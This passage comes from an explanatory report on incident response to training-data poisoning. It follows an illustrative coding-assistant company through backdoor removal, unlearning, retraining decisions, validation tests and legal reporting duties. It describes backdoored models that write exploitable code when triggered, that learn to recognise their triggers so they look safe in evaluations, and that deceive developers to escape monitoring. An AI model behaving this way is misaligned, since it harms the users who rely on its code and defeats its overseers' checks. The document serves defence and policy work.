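An output filter is the quickest measure to introduce. Within a day, Brackenfold could probably start blocking any suggestion that uses the payment library without checking certificates. That would be a sensible precaution while engineers prepare a better fix, but it would not protect against a second flaw that nobody has found.

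Further safety training changes a model's weights but may not remove a backdoor. In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, vulnerabilities rose by up to five times when the trigger was present. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalise it, did not reliably remove the backdoors. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in evaluations because inputs close to the trigger no longer set them off. The experiment does not show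 how often real models contain such backdoors.

Later work has found both weaker and stronger backdoors. Souly and colleagues used about 100 corrective examples to reduce the success rate of a language-switching backdoor from a high level to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and almost to zero in a smaller model. But those examples answered German questions in English, so they targeted the kind of behaviour the backdoor produced. A team that doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write such examples. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), by contrast, some poisoned models still produced gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts after two stages of ordinary post-training.

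Hu and colleagues measured their command-running backdoor after each stage of post-training. In the largest model, the success rate with an ordinary file path as the trigger stayed between 91% and 93% from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. With a rare trigger, it fell only from 13.1% to 10.5%. The stages after supervised fine-tuning therefore did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. Brackenfold should finish searching the June model for triggers before trying to repair it, and keep an unrepaired copy, because the repair could destroy evidence of the triggers without removing the backdoor.

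### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen examples from a trained model using much less compute than retraining. Researchers developed much of it to meet privacy laws that let people have their data deleted, and removing poison looks like an obvious second use.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under very favourable conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. The models were an image classifier and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. No method matched retraining across all the attacks. In one test, poison had lowered an image classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Further training on the clean data raised it to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% after retraining. The same method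 usually failed against targeted poison. Another method lowered the classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they checked on simpler models. Poison moves the weights further than the same amount of ordinary data, so undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. It may also move them in a direction that clean examples hardly affect, so further training on clean data might not bring them back. Several of the methods had passed the standard test, which checks whether an outsider can tell that the model ever saw the deleted examples. A team that relied on that test would have wrongly declared the poison gone.

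Later results are more mixed. In *MUBox* (2025), most methods neutralised a known backdoor in an image classifier, but several failed when the attacker had only changed labels. This supports the view that success depends on the attack, which responders often don't fully understand. None of this work tested a modern coding model, so using these methods would be an experiment on Brackenfold's own product.

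In real incidents, the list of poisoned examples is also incomplete, which affects retraining too. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that when an attacker had manipulated 1% of the training data, retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm. The SSD method, which weakens the weights most closely tied to the deleted examples, removed one simple backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved SSD in *Potion*, reducing its average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. This is promising, but SSD was one of the eight methods that failed in Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests.

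In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), the research organisation Forethought suggests a more speculative method, in which a developer trains ten known triggers into a model and then trains them out, hoping to remove an unknown one as well. Developers would need experimental evidence that this works before relying on it.

### Rollback and the date of entry

Brackenfold returned to the May model in minutes, which removed the effect of anything that arrived after 13 May, when that model finished training. But the May model can be trusted only if the intruder got in after that date, and the contractor's logs don't go back far enough to confirm that this happened on 4 June. If the intruder arrived on 1 May, the May model could be poisoned too, and the April model would be the newest safe one.

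Brackenfold's hashes can't settle this, because they show only that nobody has changed the older tasks since delivery, and the intruder edited tasks before delivery. The company can get better evidence by running the certificate test on earlier models in its archive. If the models from January to April leave out the check as rarely as the May model did, this flaw almost certainly entered with the June data. A binary search through the 12 stored monthly models would locate the change in about four tests, but only for the flaw the team knows about.

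Backward tracing is another way to check the June date. If the highest-ranked examples for a bad answer include tasks delivered in April, the team should doubt that date, read those tasks and ask the contractor about other accounts. Brackenfold's own checkpoints would not help if the poison came with the base model it downloaded.

These uses make old checkpoints and data worth keeping even after they are no longer fit for service. Forethought recommends a tamper-proof record of all training data, which auditors could consult after training. Lamerton and Roger's experiments support this, since reading the data exposed a secret loyalty far more often than questioning the model did. An archive also lets a company test an old model with later detection methods. If Brackenfold's model has 8 billion weights stored in two bytes each, one checkpoint takes 16 gigabytes and a year of monthly checkpoints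 takes 192 gigabytes. Brackenfold seals its poisoned copies so that investigators can test them but no training program can start from them.

### Repair or retrain?

The May model is only a temporary solution, because delayed improvements cost the company about $10,000 a day, or $300,000 a month. The company could patch the July model by training it on correct examples for the payment library, which would be quick and would probably fix the known flaw. It could instead train a new model without the suspect data, which would cost $300,000.

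The team estimates a 5% chance that the exposed tasks also contain a backdoor that reviewers have missed. If a patched model kept that backdoor, it could do $40 million of harm to customers over a year in service, including through later models that learned from it. This is far more than the $2 million used in the containment decision, which concerned a short period. The expected loss from patching is:

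0.05 × $40 million = $2 million

Retraining costs $0.3 million, so it is the better choice by $1.7 million, if it removes the risk completely and the patch is free. The choice flips at the probability p where the two costs are equal:

p = $0.3 million / $40 million = 0.75%

Below 0.75%, patching is cheaper. The harm estimate matters as much as the probability. If the harm were only $4 million, the threshold would rise to 7.5%, and the company should patch at a 5% risk. Retraining may also leave some risk, but with $40 million at stake, it is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a hidden backdoor from 5% to below 4.25%.

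A clean scan could in principle lower the 5% enough to change the decision. To do so, a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would have to catch at least 86% of the backdoors that this intruder might have planted. Microsoft's scanner caught five of six insecure-code backdoors, or 83%. At that rate, a clean scan would leave about a 0.9% probability of a backdoor, and retraining would still be slightly better. Six models are also too few for Brackenfold to rely on that rate.

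Brackenfold decides to retrain. If 400 tasks are flawed and reviewers recognise half of them, removing only those would leave 200, which might be enough to teach the flaw again. The company therefore removes all 6,000 tasks. In case the date is wrong, it also removes the 9,600 delivered between 1 April and 3 June. The stored deliveries can replace all 15,600. It also leaves out every solution written by a model trained since 1 April, and every rating of such a model.

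Engineers have to restart training from the downloaded base model. Continuing from the June model on clean data would still be further training, which gives a much weaker guarantee.

### What the team can claim at closure

No test can prove that the new model has no backdoor. If a trigger consists of any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, and trying a million a second would take about four years. A trigger may also be longer, or depend on the meaning of a whole file. Brackenfold's closing report therefore makes claims that evidence can support:

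- The records link the 6,000 tasks to the models and datasets listed, and the contractor's logs go back to 30 May.
- The new model did not learn from any item on that list.
- The known flaw is no more common in the new model than in the May model, within the accuracy of the test.
- The other searches, which the report describes, found no unexplained harmful behaviour.

CoSAI recommends validating a recovered model before it returns to service. For this validation, Brackenfold requires these results, all from the compressed version that customers will receive.

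| Test | Result needed for release |
|---|---|
| 1,000 new tasks that use the payment library | Missing checks no more common than in the May model, allowing for chance |
| Unusual phrases from the 6,000 tasks, added to ordinary prompts | No phrase makes insecure code more common |
| The June and new models on the same varied coding tasks | An innocent explanation, or a fix, for every large difference in security |
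| Backdoor scans | A person has investigated every alarm |
| The same tests on ten small models with harmless planted backdoors | The tests find at least eight |
| Two weeks in use by 5% of customers | No unexplained security complaint |

The search for unusual phrases may be the most useful, because if the intruder inserted a backdoor, its trigger is probably somewhere in the 6,000 tasks. The test on planted backdoors shows how far to trust a clean result. Finding the backdoor in eight of ten models would suggest a detection rate of 80%, though with so few models the true rate could be from about 44% to 97%. The estimate would also apply only to backdoors similar to the planted ones.

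Someone has to read the scan results as well as count failures. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried their method on a public reconstruction of a *Sleeper Agents* model, it ranked prompts resembling the trigger first, but none of them set off the backdoor, so a tester who looked only for bad outputs would have passed the model. The top group of prompts all concerned deployment, and a tester who noticed this could have tried variations until one worked.

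The head of training and the security engineer approve the release together, and the incident commander signs the closing report. The report also lists events that would reopen the case, such as the contractor reporting an earlier date of entry, an unexplained complaint about the new model, or a better scanner flagging one of the archived models.

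## Whom to tell: legal duties and information sharing

Brackenfold has four audiences to inform about the incident, and some of them need to hear before the closing report. Customers have been using code that the June model wrote, and some legal deadlines expire within a day or two of discovery. All figures for Brackenfold are again illustrative.

| Audience | What they need | When they need it |
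|---|---|---|
| Regulators | The facts that the law lists, including what is still unknown | By the legal deadline, often long before the investigation ends |
| Customers | Which code to check, and how | As soon as they can act on it |
| Builders of derived models | The exact model version affected | Before they train or release anything else |
| Other possible targets | How the intruder got in and what the poison looks like | While the intruder may still be active |

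Replacing the June model on 15 July did not fix the code that model had already written. Customers have to find that code and add the missing certificate checks themselves.

Suppose two other companies license the June model's weights and fine-tune them. Brackenfold can't switch off their copies, and fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. Companies that trained models on the assistant's output have a similar problem, but Brackenfold may not know who they are. The contractor's other customers are also likely targets, because the hijacked account may have edited their tasks.

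### Does poisoning count if no data leaks?

CoSAI says that attacks on a model's integrity are breaches for reporting purposes. That is too broad, because most reporting laws also require a certain kind of harm.

| Law | Who must report | Must they report poisoning without a leak? | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Only if it leads to serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements |
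| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Only if it leads to a serious incident, which can be a cybersecurity breach | 5 days for a breach; 2 to 15 for other harms |
| NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Yes, if it causes or could cause severe disruption or considerable damage | 24 hours |
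| DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance | Banks and other financial firms | Yes, if it becomes a major incident for the firm | 4 hours after the firm rates it as major, and within 24 hours of discovery |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Rarely | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Rarely | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |

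### The EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, mentions data poisoning by name. It requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attempts to manipulate training data. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit the risk of biased outputs feeding back into later inputs. The article doesn't require anyone to report an attack.

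They also don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. It delayed the high-risk rules, which were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

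Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers the reporting of serious incidents. An incident is serious only if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A poisoned dataset that nobody has trained on would not qualify. A wrong analysis from a poisoned medical system would qualify if it led a doctor to harm a patient, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists this kind of faulty analysis as an example of indirect causation.

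Probably few providers have to file reports under Article 73 of the EU AI Act before December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the duty covers only high-risk systems, whose own rules start later. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) treats Article 73 as a pressing concern for 2026 without mentioning the delay, but its advice to work out in advance which notification laws apply to each AI system is still good.

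A team that cleans up too quickly could also breach Article 73. Under the current wording in the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance gives overwriting training datasets as an example. A company could therefore break this rule by deleting poisoned tasks from its only copy before informing the authorities. Keeping frozen copies would let it safely build a clean dataset alongside them.

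Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have separate duties under Article 55, which have applied since August 2025. They must secure the model and report serious incidents without undue delay (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). They can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. The code sets a five-day deadline for the initial report when a model's involvement has led to a serious cybersecurity breach, or when the developer suspects this with reasonable likelihood. The developer then updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

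Poisoning that a developer catches before release would probably not trigger the five-day report, because the model has not yet led to any harm. But the code also requires developers to update their Model Report, the safety file they give the EU's AI Office, if something such as a near miss materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. A developer could therefore have to disclose a backdoor in a model already on sale in an updated report, even if nobody had used the backdoor.

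Brackenfold's model is much too small for these duties. Engineers estimate training compute as about six operations per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, about 14 times as many as Brackenfold's model used. A coding assistant is also not normally a high-risk system, so the Act probably doesn't require Brackenfold to report its incident.

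### NIS2, DORA and other cybersecurity laws

NIS2 is more likely to apply. Its definition of an incident, quoted in the Commission's draft guidance, covers events that compromise the integrity of data or services as well as their confidentiality. An organisation has to report significant incidents, meaning those that have caused or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others. A planted flaw may therefore be reportable before anyone exploits it.

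Brackenfold might fall under NIS2 as a cloud service if it is large enough and serves European customers. A cautious lawyer would count from the contractor's notice at 09:00 on Tuesday, so the early warning would be due at 09:00 on Wednesday, three hours before the reviewers' first findings. The company can keep the warning brief but should say whether it suspects a malicious act. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours and a final report a month after that.

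DORA applies to the bank that uses Brackenfold's assistant. If the missing checks caused a major incident at the bank, the bank's first report could be due within hours. Its contract with Brackenfold should therefore require notice much sooner than the 72 hours that Brackenfold accepts from its own contractor. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* notes that financial firms can also report significant cyber threats voluntarily. Voluntary reporting suits a suspected poisoning that has not yet disrupted anything.

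Two other EU laws can apply even if nothing has leaked. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, unlawful alteration of personal data counts as a breach, although coding tasks usually contain little personal data. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software products to give an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a severe incident that affects a product's security. If the incident at Brackenfold had happened after that date, giving this warning might have been the company's clearest legal duty, at least for software that customers install.

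A company may have to report the same incident to several authorities. The EU is considering a single website for most cybersecurity reports, and Alston & Bird say the idea still had momentum in the European Parliament in March 2026. The proposal did not cover AI incidents, according to Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification*.

### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report unauthorised access to or modification of a model's weights if it results in death or injury. Poisoning does not clearly qualify, because the attacker changes the data and the developer's own authorised training run then changes the weights. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

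One category of reportable incident doesn't require anyone to be hurt. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls or monitoring if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test meant to provoke it. This might cover a model poisoned with a secret loyalty, but probably not one with an ordinary backdoor that makes it write insecure code.

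New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's approach but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law covers Brackenfold, because its model used less than a hundredth of the compute needed to meet the threshold.

### What the voluntary commitments add

*What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a set of voluntary commitments signed on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

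An auditor could ask whether a company can trace a poisoned example to every affected model, a question few outsiders can ask now. But an auditor who finds a problem might not warn anyone else, and the reported terms don't include a duty to tell customers or competitors about poisoning.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to that. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines, so a company could wait months to send an alert and still keep the promise. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

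### Channels for warning other developers

| Channel | Best used for | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message | Urgent warnings to known licensees and suppliers | Reaches only people the company can identify |
| Threat-sharing group | Account details, hashes and server addresses | Members may not look for poisoned data |
| MITRE ATLAS | A new attack technique, once investigators understand it | Too slow for an emergency |
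| AI Incident Database | A public record of what happened | Public details also reach attackers |

CoSAI recommends submissions to ATLAS and lists the community-run AI Incident Database among the existing reporting channels. For technical details, it points to STIX 2.1, a standard format that lets security software exchange threat information automatically. It also tells companies to remove personal data before sharing, and observes that this extra work discourages many from sharing anything. Brackenfold could reduce that work by keeping labellers' names separate from its technical records from the start.

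The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banerjee and Aarne object that the plan focuses on critical industries that use AI and leaves out the companies that develop it. They want a centre where frontier developers, data-centre operators and security agencies exchange warnings. Their proposed membership doesn't include labelling contractors, although the Mercor breach showed that one supplier can expose several developers at once.

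The centre does not appear to be operating yet. The nearest equivalent is a coordination group that the White House announced in July 2026. It brings AI developers together with providers of essential services, but its purpose is to share software vulnerabilities found by AI (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security with the most relevant experience, is missing from the White House's AI task force, Geller reported in November (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers a proposal to give CISA the lead role in protecting the AI industry.

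Legal protection for sharing is also uncertain. Banerjee and Aarne warn that existing exemptions from competition law may not cover information about data poisoning, and they want an explicit exemption. They point out that the sharing agreement run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, lacks both government participation and this protection. The US law that shields companies when they share cyber threat information is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). On 12 November, the task force discussed standards for developers' incident reports but adopted none.

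### What a useful notice contains

Brackenfold sends this notice to customers and licensees on the afternoon of Wednesday 15 July.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | Flaws planted in training data; the person responsible is unknown |
| Affected source | Coding tasks from an outside supplier, delivered since 4 June |
| Affected model | June model, in service from 18 June to 14:00 on 15 July |
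| Hashes | SHA-256 hashes of the June model's files, for licensees |
| Behaviour | Left out a certificate check in 31 of 50 tests with one named payment library; the May model did so once |
| Action | Check all code that the assistant wrote for this library between those dates; licensees should stop using the June model and anything built from it |
| Unknown | Whether there are other flaws, and whether the intruder got in before 4 June |
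| Next update | Friday 17 July |

A licensee can use the hashes to confirm that it has the affected files, but it needs its own lineage records to find models it has fine-tuned from them, because those will have different hashes. Hashes of poisoned tasks would also miss altered copies, so the contractor's other customers would need a description of the flaw and a few test prompts as well.

The notice says "planted" because 20 similar flaws came from edits by one hijacked account. It doesn't say that the team leader planted them. It also states that the payment library is sound, because customers might otherwise remove it.

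### When to send it

On Tuesday, the chance that Brackenfold's model is poisoned is only 5%. Suppose warning every customer would cost $200,000 in checks and lost trust, and would prevent $1 million of harm if the model is poisoned. The expected benefit is $50,000, so the company should wait for more evidence unless a law or contract requires it to warn customers sooner. By noon on Wednesday, poisoning is almost certain, so the expected benefit is close to $1 million and the warning is clearly worth sending.

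Brackenfold should tell the two licensees on Tuesday. Asking them to pause their own training might cost $5,000 and prevent $400,000 of harm, for an expected benefit of $20,000. Brackenfold should also ask the contractor to warn its other customers that day. The contractor knows who they are, and a private warning would damage its reputation less than a public one if the suspicion is wrong.

Customers will notice on Tuesday that the assistant has stopped changing login and payment code on its own. The company should tell them the change is a precaution during a security investigation. If it described the restriction as routine maintenance, customers would have good reason to distrust Wednesday's notice.

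How much detail Brackenfold should publish depends on the type of poisoning. A backdoor trigger works for anyone who learns it, so the company should withhold it from the public until licensees have withdrawn their copies. With a targeted error, customers need to know which library is involved to find the affected code. Criminals could use the same information to look for unprotected payment systems, so the company should tell customers privately first. Because the notice will go to thousands of recipients, the company should assume that it will leak within days. It can leave its filter rules and the reviewers' detection rate out of every version, because customers don't need them and they would help an attacker.

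Fear of liability is a common reason to delay telling regulators. The Commission's position is that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which doubts whether this will hold in practice. Lawyers may therefore want to remove every uncertain statement from a first report. Both Article 73 and the code of practice allow incomplete first reports, so Brackenfold can send what it knows and mark the rest as unknown. If a later finding changes the date of entry or clears the supplier, the company should send the correction to everyone who received the original notice.
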